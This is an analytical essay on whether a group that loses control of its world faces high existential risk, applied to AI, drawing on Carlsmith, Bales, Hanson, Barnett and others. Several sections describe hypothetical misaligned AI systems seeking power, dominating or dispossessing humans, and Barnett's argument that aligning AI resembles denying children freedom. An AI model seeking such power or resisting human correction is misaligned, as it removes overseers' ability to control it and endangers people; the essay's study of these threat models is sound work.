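# Does a group that lacks control over its world face a high existential risk?

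## The question and the argument behind it

An existential risk, in the usual sense, is a risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose most of the good future open to it. Many people who write about artificial intelligence (AI) think that it carries such a risk. A common argument for this view is that AI systems may come to do most of the work and make most of the decisions, that humans would then no longer control the world, and that a species that does not control its world will probably come to a bad end. The last step is the inference from powerlessness. It does not depend on anything specific to computers, so one can also test it on earlier generations, conquered peoples or animals.

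Two commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want to do the most good they can, argued about this step in the spring of 2024. On 30 April, Vasco Grilo (2024) linked to the paper *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* in a post of the same name. Cohen and Hutter (2025) later published the paper in *AI Magazine*. An imitation learner is an AI system that learns to behave like humans by copying them. The paper's basic argument is that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had such control. A system that took over the world and let humanity die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a human.

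Matthew Barnett agreed with the conclusion but thought the argument for it was weak. He wrote that no human has taken over the world because no human has ever been able to, and that nobody has data on what people would do with that much power. He expected imitation learners to be safe mainly because they would not be very powerful, but he called relying on that alone unsound in the long run.

The next day, Grilo asked Barnett what time scale he had in mind. He argued that people 500 years ago had little control over the people of today, but that this alone does not imply they faced a high existential risk. He quoted the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks that people should give AI the same indulgence they give to other descendants they cannot control. Barnett agreed with Hanson on this point, but still expected humans to become an ever smaller part of a world full of AIs, which might come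 to threaten them as industrial societies threaten hunter-gatherers. Grilo replied that a shrinking share does not by itself imply a great risk. People born before 1960 hold a falling share of the world's resources, and he would not call people born after 1960 a great risk to them. Barnett answered that in some ordinary senses they are, since younger voters can cut medical spending or tax accumulated wealth. He suspected that part of the disagreement was about time scales, because he was worried only about the long term.

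Barnett began with the weakness of AI systems, but Grilo's reply was about the weakness of humans. The two are connected, because safety that depends on an AI being weak ends when the AI becomes strong. But concluding that humans would then be in danger requires the further assumption that being weaker puts a group in danger, which Grilo denied.

### Ancestors and neighbours

Grilo and Barnett were to some extent answering different questions. Grilo's 500-year example concerns earlier people who cannot control a later world. The people of 1524 are dead, so nobody today can starve them or take their land, and they can lose only what they hoped would come after them, such as descendants, a language or a faith. Barnett's example is a band of hunter-gatherers in an industrial country, who live alongside a stronger society that runs their world and may want the land they depend on. Evidence about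 one case is therefore weak evidence about the other.

The example of people born before and after 1960 is closer to Barnett's case because both groups are alive and use the same hospitals. Humans who lived to see AI systems run the world would also share resources with those systems. An AI system might be a descendant in Hanson's sense and still compete with the people who built it for land and electricity.

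In the film *The Matrix*, machines keep humans in a simulated world. Ben Garfinkel suggests that these humans may have no less influence over the long-run future than hunter-gatherers had twenty thousand years ago, but that they have far less control over their own lives. He doubts that any generation has chosen the future. Nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming would displace hunting, or that states and slavery would spread.

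A powerless group here means one that cannot decide, or reliably influence, how the world it lives in develops. Having no say over the present day does not by itself make the people of 1524 powerless in this sense. If Garfinkel is right, they may have been powerless anyway, because they had little control over their own century. Even then, their situation would differ from that of humans in a world run by AI systems, because nobody would have been in control of theirs.

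### Whose catastrophe, and by when

The standard vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), which sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A risk is "terminal" if it would annihilate its victims or cripple them irreversibly. Genocide is a local terminal risk, and Bostrom notes that it has destroyed several American Indian nations. He reserves "existential" for risks that are both terminal and global, those that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

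On that usage, the destruction of one people is never an existential catastrophe. This makes it awkward to learn from history, because every people that history records as destroyed was only part of humanity. The concept can easily be extended so that an existential catastrophe for a group is its extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of the good future open to it. This wider usage requires always saying which group is meant.

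Existential catastrophes include more than extinction. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives the example of an oppressive regime that takes permanent control of the whole world and leaves most future people with very poor lives. She also points out that the disappearance of *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view, provided that the beings who take over are also intelligent and sentient. Barnett similarly allowed that the decline of biological humans might not count as an "existential risk", while insisting that AI carries a great risk to humanity. Both claims can be true because biological humans could lose everything in a future where Earth-originating intelligent life does well.

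Existential risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe for a named group over a stated period. The number is meaningless without the period because, as Greaves observes, humanity will certainly die out at some point, if only through the heat death of the universe. Over unlimited time, the probability of extinction is therefore 100% for every group, powerful or not. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) likewise treats a probability of avoiding extinction as uninformative unless its time span is given.

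Asteroids show how much the level of risk depends on the period considered. Bostrom cites an estimate that a body at least a kilometre across hits the Earth about once in half a million years. At that rate, the chance of a hit is roughly 0.1% in any 500 years and above 99.9% in five million years. Most such hits would probably not cause extinction, which he thinks would take a body 3 to 10 kilometres across. Barnett and Grilo could likewise have agreed about the next fifty years but disagreed about the next five thousand.

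The 500-year example also does not specify which group it refers to. If "humans 500 years ago" means the individuals then alive, they were at risk for only about a century, until the last of them died. If it means humanity, the period of risk includes the present and the future.

Alignment is how far an AI system's goals include the interests of humans. As Sienicki and Sienicki describe the problem, developers train modern systems rather than writing out their goals line by line, so a system may learn objectives that differ from what its designers intended. A system that does what its designers intended may still be misaligned, because designers may intend things that are bad for everyone else. Alignment is also separate from control, since humans could hand all control to a system that cared about them or keep control of one that did not.

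### The argument, premise by premise

Neither commenter wrote the reasoning out in full. For any group and any stated period, it needs something like the following.

1. Another party decides how the world develops, and the group can neither decide this nor reliably influence it.
2. That party gives little or no weight to the group's survival and prospects.
3. At some time in the period, the party's aims conflict with something that the group cannot do without.
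4. When this happens the party goes ahead, and the group can neither stop it nor get out of the way.
5. The damage is bad enough, and lasting enough, to destroy the group or the good future open to it.
6. So the group suffers an existential catastrophe within the period.

The inference from powerlessness skips the steps between the argument's first line and its last. Lack of control supports part of what is skipped, since a group without influence will find it hard to stop anyone, but it does not show that the stronger party is indifferent to the group or that their needs conflict. A ruler who is indifferent to a group and wants nothing it has may leave it alone for a very long time. In the AI case, the premise about indifference is about alignment, and a person can accept that humans will lose control without accepting that AI will be indifferent to them.

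The best-known published version of the argument about AI, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022), treats the step from disempowerment to catastrophe as a separate claim. It makes six claims about the years up to 2070 and assigns each a probability conditional on the earlier ones being true. The claims concern AI systems that make plans, understand what power is useful for, and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power.

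| Claim, by 2070 | Probability, given the claims above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
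| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

(In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without revising the separate lines.)

Carlsmith's 95% is a judgement about a much narrower case than the inference from powerlessness, so it supports that inference less strongly than it appears to. By the last line, he has already assumed that the systems are misaligned, that they took power without anyone intending it, and that the loss is permanent. These assumptions supply most of what the bare inference leaves out. He also says that he had not thought about this line very much. It deserves more thought, because the total is proportional to it. Replacing 95% with 50%, with everything else unchanged, lowers the answer from about 5% to under 3%.

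### Guaranteed, likely, or only more likely

Someone who says that a powerless group is in danger may mean that powerlessness guarantees a catastrophe, that it makes one likely, or only that it raises the probability. Write *L* for "the group lacks control" and *C* for "the group suffers an existential catastrophe within the period". The claims are then:

- guarantee: P(*C* | *L*) = 1
- likelihood: P(*C* | *L*) is high, say above one half
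- increase: P(*C* | *L*) > P(*C* | not *L*)

A single powerless group that survives the period intact is enough to refute the claim that lack of control guarantees catastrophe. This refutation shows little, because Barnett never claimed a guarantee, and Carlsmith went no higher than 95% for a situation far worse than lack of control.

The argument that loss of control would probably lead to ruin depends on the claim that powerless groups are likely to perish. A single survivor does not refute that claim, since one in ten groups would survive even if nine in ten perished. But a survivor is some evidence against it. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that 90% of powerless groups perish and that 10% do. After learning that one such group, picked at random, has survived, they should consider the 10% figure nine times as likely as the 90% figure. Humanity's own past is a poor source of such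 evidence, because people can only look back on a past in which their species survived.

Grilo said that lack of control *alone* does not imply a high risk, which is a more careful claim than "they survived". A case supports it if people lacked control and their risk was low, whatever happened afterwards. Bostrom's view gives the claim some support. He thinks that, apart from asteroid and comet impacts, humanity probably faced no significant existential risks before the middle of the twentieth century. If he is right, and if the people of 1524 count as powerless at all, then powerlessness alone is not enough to make a catastrophe likely. But someone could still hold that catastrophe is likely for groups that are powerless in a particular way, such as those that live beside a stronger party with no regard for them. The 500-year example is not evidence against that claim, which is the one that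 matters for AI.

The claim that lacking control increases existential risk compares groups that have control with groups that lack it, so no single case can refute it. It is the most plausible of the three claims, since a group without influence has one less way to defend itself. But it is not obviously true, because existential risk has also risen as humanity gained more power over nature than ever before. According to Bostrom, the first man-made existential risk was the first test of an atomic bomb, and the nuclear arsenals of the United States and the Soviet Union later created a much greater one.

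Even a tenfold increase in risk may also be small in absolute terms. A rise from 0.1% to 1% over a century still leaves a 99% chance of escape. The forum essay *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* imagines learned bees who foresee the rise of humans and urge the hive to prepare against subjugation or eradication. The bees would be right that human activity raises their risk, but they would give that risk too much weight because they overlooked how hard it is for humans to replace pollination.

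## What a group loses with control, and whether that is already a catastrophe

The learned bees feared subjugation as well as eradication, and a hive can be subjugated without being eradicated. People who lose control of their world may similarly come under someone else's orders, become unable to feed themselves, or lose their say in decisions that shape the future while their daily lives stay much the same. Some of these losses are catastrophes on any view, but others count as catastrophes only under particular definitions. The choice of definition can therefore settle whether powerlessness implies a high existential risk before anyone has examined a powerless group.

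### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales starts by distinguishing two senses of "power". A person has *power over* someone to the extent that they can get that person to do things they would not otherwise do. A person has *power to* do things to the extent that they can carry out a broad range of actions. A rich hermit, for example, has a lot of power to do things but hardly any power over other people.

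Having power over people need not disempower them. Bales borrows an example from the philosopher Amy Allen, an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays in which position. The players do things they would not do if left to themselves, but they have agreed to this, and the coach uses the power to improve their skills, help them bond and further their careers. It would be odd to call them disempowered. A group can therefore live under someone else's direction without losing anything.

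The coach's power is legitimate. When one party has illegitimate power over another, Bales calls it domination, the first of his three kinds of disempowerment. He mostly avoids saying what makes power illegitimate, but he thinks one factor is whether its holder could use it against the interests of the people under it, or without responding to those interests.

His second kind, incapacitation, is the loss of the means to build a decent life, such as food, shelter and social ties. This can happen without anyone giving orders. For example, if a mine drains the wells of a farming village, the villagers may be incapacitated. The third kind is disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses whatever influence it would otherwise have had over the decisions that shape civilisation. People can be disenfranchised while living very comfortably.

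Domination also has a weaker form, which is having power over others, and a stronger form, which is actively exercising it. The philosopher Philip Pettit defends an account of freedom on which a master who never gives an order still dominates his slaves, because he could give one. By that standard, AI systems that ran the armed forces and the economy would very probably dominate humans even if they left everyone alone. Bales thinks this is fairly clear, except that some AI systems might set up institutions to stop the others from abusing humans. He therefore focuses mostly on whether AI systems would actively exercise their power.

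He also sets human extinction aside, but describes how it relates to disenfranchisement. Extinct humans would ordinarily have no influence. Disenfranchisement also removes a safeguard against extinction, because many of today's decision-makers care whether humanity continues to exist. This supports the claim that losing control *increases* existential risk, but doesn't establish by how much. That depends on how much the safeguard reduces the risk now and on what replaces it.

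### How strong the AI systems would have to be

Bales assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will seek and gain substantial power and will not care about human flourishing, though he himself guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. He then asks whether this would disempower humans.

Bales thinks that one argument for expecting humans to lose power to AI systems confuses two senses of power, domination and the power to do things. The argument is that whenever one party gains power another loses it, so humans will probably be among the losers if AI systems gain power. Domination does require a loser, since nobody can dominate without a victim, but one party can gain power to do things without another losing it. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer may become rich, and her patients become healthier, so both can do more than before. The usual reason for expecting AI systems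 to seek power is that it helps with almost any goal, and this reason concerns the power to do things. Humans do not automatically lose when an AI system gains that kind of power.

In one of two longer routes from AI power to human disempowerment, AI systems take power over humans because human labour is useful to them, or because humans who are free to act might shut them down or build a rival. Bales points out that this needs a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. A weak system could not control humans, while a vastly superior one would gain little from their work and have little reason to fear them. There may be no such zone, because any system strong enough to control humans may already be too strong to benefit much from doing so. The effects could also be mild. A rich AI system could hire people, and it might protect itself by keeping a few dangerous technologies from them, as governments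 already do.

The other route does not require AI systems to control anyone. A system that gathers land, materials and factories may leave less for humans, or make the world harder for them to live in. It could do this even to people who were no use and no threat to it, so there is no Goldilocks zone here. The danger depends on how many resources the system's goal calls for. Bales gives the example of a stock-trading system whose goal is to advise, within the next minute, on whether to make one particular trade. It needs few resources and has no reason to run civilisation. A system whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, could always use more. If it were also able to seize basically everything, it would leave humans without what they need to live. Bales allows that a very large number of systems with modest needs might have a similar effect, much as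 locusts can strip an area of its plants.

Bales therefore concludes that the most radical forms of human disempowerment require extremely strong forms of AI empowerment. Radical disempowerment is most likely if AI systems are far more capable than humans, have goals of almost unlimited scope that humans cannot correct, and find it better to take things by force than to cooperate. It doesn't require all of these conditions, but the case for expecting it is notably weaker without them. Bales grants that the case is relatively strong if the assumptions of Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky hold, but he calls the existing arguments for those assumptions speculative and thinks the matter is unsettled.

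His conclusion is about AI systems that actively seize power. He mentions that AI might also make the world too complex for humans to understand or meaningfully shape, but leaves that possibility for others to examine. That would also be disenfranchisement, and it does not obviously require any system to have boundless goals. His argument therefore gives some reason to doubt the most violent scenarios, but much less reason to doubt that humans could be gradually disempowered.

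### Losing a control that nobody had

Disenfranchisement is the loss of influence, and humanity may not have much influence to lose. In *Are We Losing Control?*, the engineer Edward Lee (2021) calls the idea of 7.8 billion people collectively controlling anything "patently absurd". He thinks technology evolves in a roughly Darwinian way. Engineers supply the mutations, and users and their culture do much of the selecting. He quotes the French philosopher Alain, who argued that Brittany's boatbuilders copy the fishing boats that come back, so the sea really designs them. Lee concludes that humans are not losing control, because "we can't lose what we don't have". He does think people can nudge the process, just as gentle nudging can redirect a supertanker.

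Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, mention this objection and define control in a way that lets humanity have some. Being in control means being able to set plausibly attainable goals and then reliably achieve them. The goal has to be something that would not happen anyway, so humanity does not control the sun even though it reliably gets a sunrise every morning.

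Chin and colleagues accept much of Lee's picture. They write that humanity has "no defined locus of authority" and no explicit objectives, and that its goals emerge from what billions of people and countless institutions do. But a group can pursue a goal without a single chain of command. When scientists found that certain chemicals were thinning the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban them, and the layer gradually began to recover. Chin and colleagues see this as a case of humanity noticing a problem, deciding what to do and doing it. Lee could describe the same events as a successful nudge. Humanity has never had control if that requires someone in charge, but if it only requires that people can reliably reach some of their shared goals, then they have had some control and could lose it.

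On this definition, "humans have lost control" is incomplete unless we say which humans lost control, and of what. Chin and colleagues illustrate this with the *Titanic*. The captain lost control of the ship and of his life. Some passengers lost their belongings and arrived late, but still achieved their more important goals of staying alive and getting to America.

Bales's notion of disenfranchisement avoids Lee's objection in a different way. He compares the influence humans have with what they would otherwise have had, and he counts influence of any sort, including the whims of a single human dictator. By this measure, humanity as a whole was not disenfranchised in medieval times, even though a peasant may have had no say in anything. Human needs could shape events without anyone directing them, because the many people who each had a small effect needed food and breathable air, and most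 wanted their children to live. Humanity can lose this influence even if it never had collective control, because AI systems might come to make most of the decisions that people now make.

A world that nobody controls is also different from one that someone else controls. The full argument began with another party that decides how the world develops, and a drifting world has no such party. Drift can still ruin a group. The unplanned spread of farming, for example, was bad for hunters. But a ruler can have aims that conflict with the group's survival and can resist its attempts to save itself, while in a drifting world nobody does either. A ruler can also protect the group in ways that drift never would, so a lot more depends on what the ruler wants.

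Humans could also lose control without anyone else gaining it. Chin and colleagues mention courts that receive so much AI-generated fake evidence that they can no longer cope. The judges would have lost control of their work, but no AI system would be running the courts. Evidence that people are losing control of an institution is therefore weak evidence that another party is taking over. The loss may also be temporary or even harmless. A driver who skids on a wet road often recovers and arrives safely, though a skid can also be fatal.

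### Competing definitions of existential catastrophe

In a 2014 version of his definition, which Bales quotes, Bostrom specified that the potential at stake is for "future desirable development". The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord's definition seems more focused on humans, but he adds that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents that we give rise to. His definition, like Bostrom's, therefore leaves room for a good future in which humans have no power.

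Neither definition mentions control. Losing it is a catastrophe only if potential is lost too, and Ord deliberately leaves open what potential is. In a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith explains why it is hard to define. If humanity's potential is as good as the best future still open to it, hardly any takeover would destroy that potential, because a future can be open even though nobody is going to choose it, just as it is open to Carlsmith to jump out of a window. A totalitarian regime could choose to free everyone tomorrow, and an AI system that had taken over the world could choose to build a paradise.

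One could instead measure potential by the expected value of the future. But then learning that the universe is much smaller than people had thought could count as an existential catastrophe, even though nothing else had happened. Carlsmith does not try to solve this problem. He uses a looser definition, on which an existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces the value of the paths civilisation could realistically take.

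Even the looser definition leaves some cases undecided. Bales describes a future in which humans keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation. The AI systems might leave humans the Earth because they care about them a little, or because humans have weapons so destructive that the Earth isn't worth the fight. Humans would have no say in most of what happens. Bales counts this as disenfranchisement, but he is less sure that it is "disempowerment".

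This outcome might be quite good for humans compared with the present. But it could still lose nearly all the value of a galaxy that humans might have settled themselves, unless what the AI systems build is valuable too. Bales links this problem to whether morality is insatiable, meaning that it demands using vast resources wherever they are available. People who disagree about that could also disagree about whether this future is an existential catastrophe, even if they agree on every fact about it.

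Sienicki and Sienicki count permanent human disempowerment as an existential endpoint, alongside human extinction and the irreversible collapse of civilisation. Humanity is disempowered in this sense when it permanently loses meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and has no realistic way of getting it back. People might remain numerous and prosperous throughout.

Sienicki and Sienicki count a loss of influence as a catastrophe only if it is permanent and extensive enough to curtail humanity's future potential. Dependence on AI, temporary delegation and a limited interruption of control do not qualify. To avoid such a loss, humans must have some practical ability to challenge decisions and to change the goals and rules under which AI systems operate, but they need not supervise every decision or understand every machine. Sienicki and Sienicki admit that applying this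 test requires value judgements about which kinds of influence matter and whose interests those with influence represent.

They also distinguish how much influence people have from how likely they are to keep it or get it back. The first quantity is *H*(*t*), which runs from 0 for no meaningful influence at time *t* to 1 for strong influence. The second is

*Q* = P(humans avoid permanent loss of influence | *F*)

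where *F* is some hazardous process involving AI. An occupied country with good prospects of liberation has a low *H* and a high *Q*. A population that still makes its own decisions, but has started to give them up in a way that it will probably be unable to reverse, has a high *H* and a low *Q*.

A low value of either does not prove that the loss is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly argue that a collapsed civilisation's failure to recover by a particular date does not show that recovery is impossible. One would have to explain why recovery will remain impossible. Calling a living population permanently disempowered is therefore a prediction.

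### Carlsmith's defence and Barnett's objection

Carlsmith's definition requires a drastic loss of value, so he cannot simply stipulate that permanent disempowerment is a catastrophe. He defends the claim mostly by responding to optimists, who expect that misaligned AI systems would create a good future anyway. To them, losing power to such systems will seem much less bad.

One reason for such optimism is that sufficiently intelligent beings might all come to pursue the same goals because those goals are objectively right. Carlsmith thinks this is a bad reason. If someone builds a program to lose at chess, making it more intelligent will not change its goal to winning. Another possible reason is that intelligent agents might converge on cooperative behaviour because cooperation benefits them. He finds this harder to evaluate, but notes that intelligent and strategic humans have committed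 many atrocities. He also thinks it would be unwise to rely on AI systems having such incentives when they are much more powerful than the humans they deal with.

He lists some other reasons for optimism. The AI systems might be conscious, feel pleasure, get what they want, or share some human values. He doesn't examine these possibilities, and a reader who takes AI consciousness seriously could reasonably give the premise a lower probability than he does.

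Carlsmith also cares about how humans come to lose power. If they share power with AI systems, he wants them to do so on purpose and with full knowledge, rather than have AI systems force it on them. He does not claim that humans have a deep right to rule over AI systems. Such systems might have legitimate claims to political rights, and sharing power with them may eventually be right.

This is hard to fit with his definition, which depends only on how valuable the future is. A good future would be just as valuable if humans reached it by accident rather than by choice. The best reply for him is probably that a future humans did not choose is less likely to be good for them. That seems right, but it depends on what the AI systems would do with their power, so it needs evidence about their goals.

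Barnett, whose exchange with Grilo began the discussion of the inference, objects more fundamentally, because he does not think people should treat human disempowerment as the central evil to avoid. He distinguishes violent from peaceful disempowerment. In the peaceful case, the human share of wealth, status and decision-making falls, perhaps to a very low level, but humans keep their rights and nobody attacks them or takes what they own. He compares humans in this position to the landed aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution, who stopped dominating society. Many of them still lived well, because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense.

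Barnett's moral argument starts from the way parents let their children grow up, become free and perhaps become powerful. If an AI system has the kind of mind that would entitle a human to freedom, he sees no good reason to deny it freedom merely because it is not biological. He asks readers to imagine genetically engineered people who exist only to serve their parents, and whose own wishes are treated as defects to be corrected. Most people would find this horrifying, and he thinks much of the talk about aligning AI is uncomfortably similar. He accepts that there are practical reasons to be more careful with AI systems than with young adults, whose behaviour is far more familiar.

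Barnett and Carlsmith both think that AI systems could matter morally and that humans might rightly share power with them. They differ mainly in what they expect from unaligned systems. Barnett thinks such systems would probably have rich and varied preferences that are worth satisfying, while Carlsmith is much less willing to count on a good outcome.

If Barnett is right, disenfranchisement is not a catastrophe in itself, but it does not follow that disenfranchised people are safe. He would not count an AI civilisation as peaceful if it left humans destitute or heated the atmosphere until they all died. Because his definition of the peaceful case excludes these outcomes, his argument cannot show how often a powerless group will get that case rather than the violent one.

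### When the conclusion is true by definition

Suppose that a group has lost control and will never get it back. Either it lives on in decent conditions without a say, or it is ruined, meaning that it dies out or permanently loses the means to a decent life. Write *D* for the first outcome and *R* for the second. If permanent loss of control is enough for a catastrophe, both outcomes count, and

P(catastrophe | permanent loss of control) = P(*D*) + P(*R*) = 1.

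The inference from powerlessness to catastrophe is then trivial, since it holds whatever the facts about AI systems or history are. If only ruin counts as a catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe is P(*R*), which could be anything from 0 to 1. Estimating it requires evidence about how stronger parties treat weaker ones.

Suppose a hundred groups have permanently lost control, and eighty live decently while twenty are ruined. Their existential risk is 100% on the wide definition and 20% on the narrow one. Both figures are correct, but the 100% follows from the definition alone, so it would be a mistake to react to it as though it were the chance of dying out.

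A group that lacks control today may regain it, so even the wide definition does not settle how high its risk is. Suppose that out of a hundred such groups, fifty regain their influence, forty live decently without it for good, and ten are ruined. The risk is then 50% under the wide definition and 10% under the narrow one. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore do not make the inference trivial, because they require evidence that the loss is permanent. Definitions based on potential, such as Ord's, usually give a figure in between, because they add to the ten ruined groups those of the forty whose future has become drastically worse than it could have been. Deciding which ones these are takes a view about value as well as evidence.

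### Three populations

The definitions disagree most about groups that are powerless but not obviously suffering.

| Population | Permanent loss of control is enough | The future must be drastically worse | Only extinction or ruin counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosperous, and permanently without a say | Catastrophe | Depends on what the group could have become and on the worth of what others build | No catastrophe while the prosperity lasts |
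| Permanently under a benevolent guardian | Catastrophe | Probably none, if the guardian uses the future well | No catastrophe while the guardian stays benevolent and able |
| Excluded, but able to regain its influence | No catastrophe | None, unless the exclusion does lasting damage | Depends on what happens before the exclusion ends |

The prosperous population is disenfranchised but not incapacitated. It may be doing well only because nobody wants what it has, or because taking it isn't worth the effort, as with the humans who keep the Earth in Bales's example. Its prospects depend on how long those reasons last. On the widest definition, its catastrophe has already happened, so its existential risk is 100% whether it will prosper for another million years or starve next winter. Someone trying to protect these people would also need to know their risk on the narrower definition.

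The second population's loss is less clear. On one view, which Bales takes from Allen, power over someone is not domination if the holder uses it for that person's benefit. The guardian then resembles the basketball coach, although people can leave a team more easily than a civilisation. On Pettit's view, the guardian still dominates, because it could turn against its wards whenever it chose. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued this about friendly AI. But a guardian could have complete power to destroy a population and only a tiny probability of ever using it, so domination can be total even when the guardian poses very little risk of ruin.

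The wards have lost the ability to correct their guardian if it changes or makes a mistake. If they could vote it out of office, they would not be permanently disempowered in Sienicki and Sienicki's sense, even if they never did so. Without that power they might be, even if they were all happy with the arrangement.

The third population might arise from a possibility that Bales raises in a note. An AI system controls humans while they are useful or threatening to it, then becomes so capable that they are neither, and stops controlling them. Their disempowerment would be temporary, so it would not be an existential catastrophe on any of these definitions unless it did permanent harm. But people who could regain control in fifty years still have to survive until then, and an exclusion that starts out reversible may not stay that way. Carlsmith doubts that arrangements in which humans share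 power with misaligned systems would be stable in the long run. Systems with long-term goals that had already gained power against human wishes would keep having reasons and opportunities to acquire more.

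## Past generations and the people who came after them

Every past generation has handed the world on to people it could not control. If losing control usually led to ruin, grandchildren would often have ruined their grandparents' generation, but this has been uncommon. Robin Hanson, the economist Grilo quoted in his exchange with Barnett, bases an argument about AI on this observation.

### Hanson's argument

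An early version of this argument is Hanson's 2012 comment on "Intelligence Explosion", a paper in which Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon warned about machines far more capable than humans. Hanson starts from three long trends. Humanity's power has grown. That growth has sped up, mostly in a few big jumps such as the arrival of farming and industry. Values have also changed, and faster when power grew faster. If change keeps speeding up and people live at least as long as before, each lifetime will contain more change. Older people will then share the world with younger people who are more powerful than they are and who differ from them more than in the past.

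Muehlhauser and Salamon wrote that humans could offer superior machines nothing the machines could not produce better themselves, and that the machines might incidentally destroy what humans value. Hanson quoted the passage but replaced the machines with "descendants". He thinks the worry comes from successors having more power and different values, and that it hardly matters whether they are machines or "biological meat".

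In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, a 2023 essay in the magazine Quillette, Hanson goes further and calls future AI systems "literally our descendants". He defines a person's "genes" as whatever parts of them code for their own behaviour and that of their descendants. On this definition, most human genes have been in culture rather than DNA for at least ten thousand years. People are now building AI systems to express and value things like friendship, music and law, and those systems will help to build later ones, so they will pass on human genes in this sense. He thinks it would be an evolutionary mistake to fight them for being strange.

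Together with the remarks that Grilo quoted, this gives the following argument.

1. People expect their descendants to become more powerful than they are, to hold different values, and to win conflicts with them.
2. People accept this.
3. AI systems are descendants too.
4. So people should accept the same from AI systems.

The conclusion is about which standard to apply, while Grilo was discussing how high a risk is. People could be right to accept powerful AI descendants even if those descendants later replaced them. An interview with Hanson is titled *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*. To conclude that humans would be safe, one must also assume that earlier generations were safe from their descendants and that whatever protected them would also protect humans from AI.

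Hanson has separate reasons for doubting that AI will suddenly kill everyone. In another 2023 essay, quoted at length in Panickssery (2023), *"What Are Reasonable AI Fears?" by Robin Hanson*, he puts the probability that a single system will rapidly improve itself and take over at well below 1%. He argues that big technical advances are rare, as are broad ones and secret ones, and that owners would probably notice if a valuable system's goals changed radically. These claims about how AI will develop do not depend on whether AI systems are descendants.

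### Did earlier generations accept it?

People disagree about how far values have changed. Hanson said on the podcast Bankless in 2023 that people have rejected much of what their ancestors held most dear, including their religions, patriotism and loyalty to clans. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in a debate that the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Mowshowitz thought that an average ancient Greek brought to the present would get over the shock and find a lot of value in it. He also said he would be mostly fine with a galaxy-wide civilisation that had the values of China in 2000 BC, and suggested that this is because of how biological humans work.

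If Mowshowitz is right, earlier generations gave up less than Hanson thinks, and humans might give up more to AI. Garfinkel similarly thinks human biology strongly favours certain values and that an AI system need not have the same biases. Hanson replies that anthropologists have found humans extremely malleable. But even a very wide range of human cultures may be a small part of the range open to machines.

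The premise that people accept all this is weaker, and Hanson himself gives a reason to doubt it. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), he writes that if people had really understood what changes were coming, most would probably have voted against most of them, and he thinks ignorance of the future helped progress continue. If so, earlier generations did not knowingly accept being overtaken by people with alien values. They either failed to foresee it or could not prevent it, so the fact that it happened is poor evidence of what they would have thought acceptable.

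Hanson has a stronger objection to the alternative, which is to hold back growth until people are assured of total control over their successors' values. He calls those who would do this "value totalitarians." The plan requires every team building AI to agree on good values, or the first successful team to stop all the others. He doubts this is feasible and dislikes the concentration of power it would need, though he admits it belongs among the options.

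### What the 500-year example measures

The lesson of Grilo's 500-year example depends on what the people of 1524 could have lost. The example shows nothing about their own lives, because it leaves out the only later people who could have starved or robbed them, which are those whose lives overlapped with theirs, such as their children and grandchildren.

Past generations' lineage survived, but the growing power of later people was never much of a threat to it, because later people were the lineage. A family whose grandchildren grow rich and strong is less likely to die out, even if the grandchildren despise everything their grandparents believed. If AI systems grew rich and strong, that by itself would not make the human lineage any safer, because they could flourish for a million years after the last human died. In 1524, the survival of a generation's successors was also the survival of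 its lineage. The same would be true of AI successors only if AI systems count as part of the lineage.

If the people of 1524 were going to lose their values, the example may even count against Grilo. Someone from 1524 who believed that a future without their faith would be worthless could look at a secular modern city and conclude that the catastrophe had already happened. Hanson and Mowshowitz disagree about whether many of them would still think so after learning more about the modern world.

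Asking people today whether they are glad that the ancient Greeks did not control the future is a poor way to settle this. Carlsmith points out that almost anyone is glad that the process that created them gave them their values. Beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad too, if some terrible mistake filled the future with them. He thinks a better first test is whether the Greeks would be glad on reflection. They might be, if someone could have convinced Aristotle that slavery is wrong. Hanson cannot easily give this answer, because he denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed.

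### Only surviving lineages can look back

The survival of the human lineage is also weaker evidence than it seems. Imagine a thousand separate lineages in 1524, each with the same probability *r* of dying out by today. If *r* is 10%, about 900 of them remain, and if *r* is 90%, about 100 do. Either way, the members of every remaining lineage look back on five centuries without an extinction. For any *r* below 1,

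P(the record shows survival | someone is left to read it, *r*) = 1.

Readers of the record therefore cannot tell whether *r* was 10% or 90%. An outsider who picked one of the thousand lineages in 1524 and found it alive today would learn much more about *r*, because that lineage might have died out.

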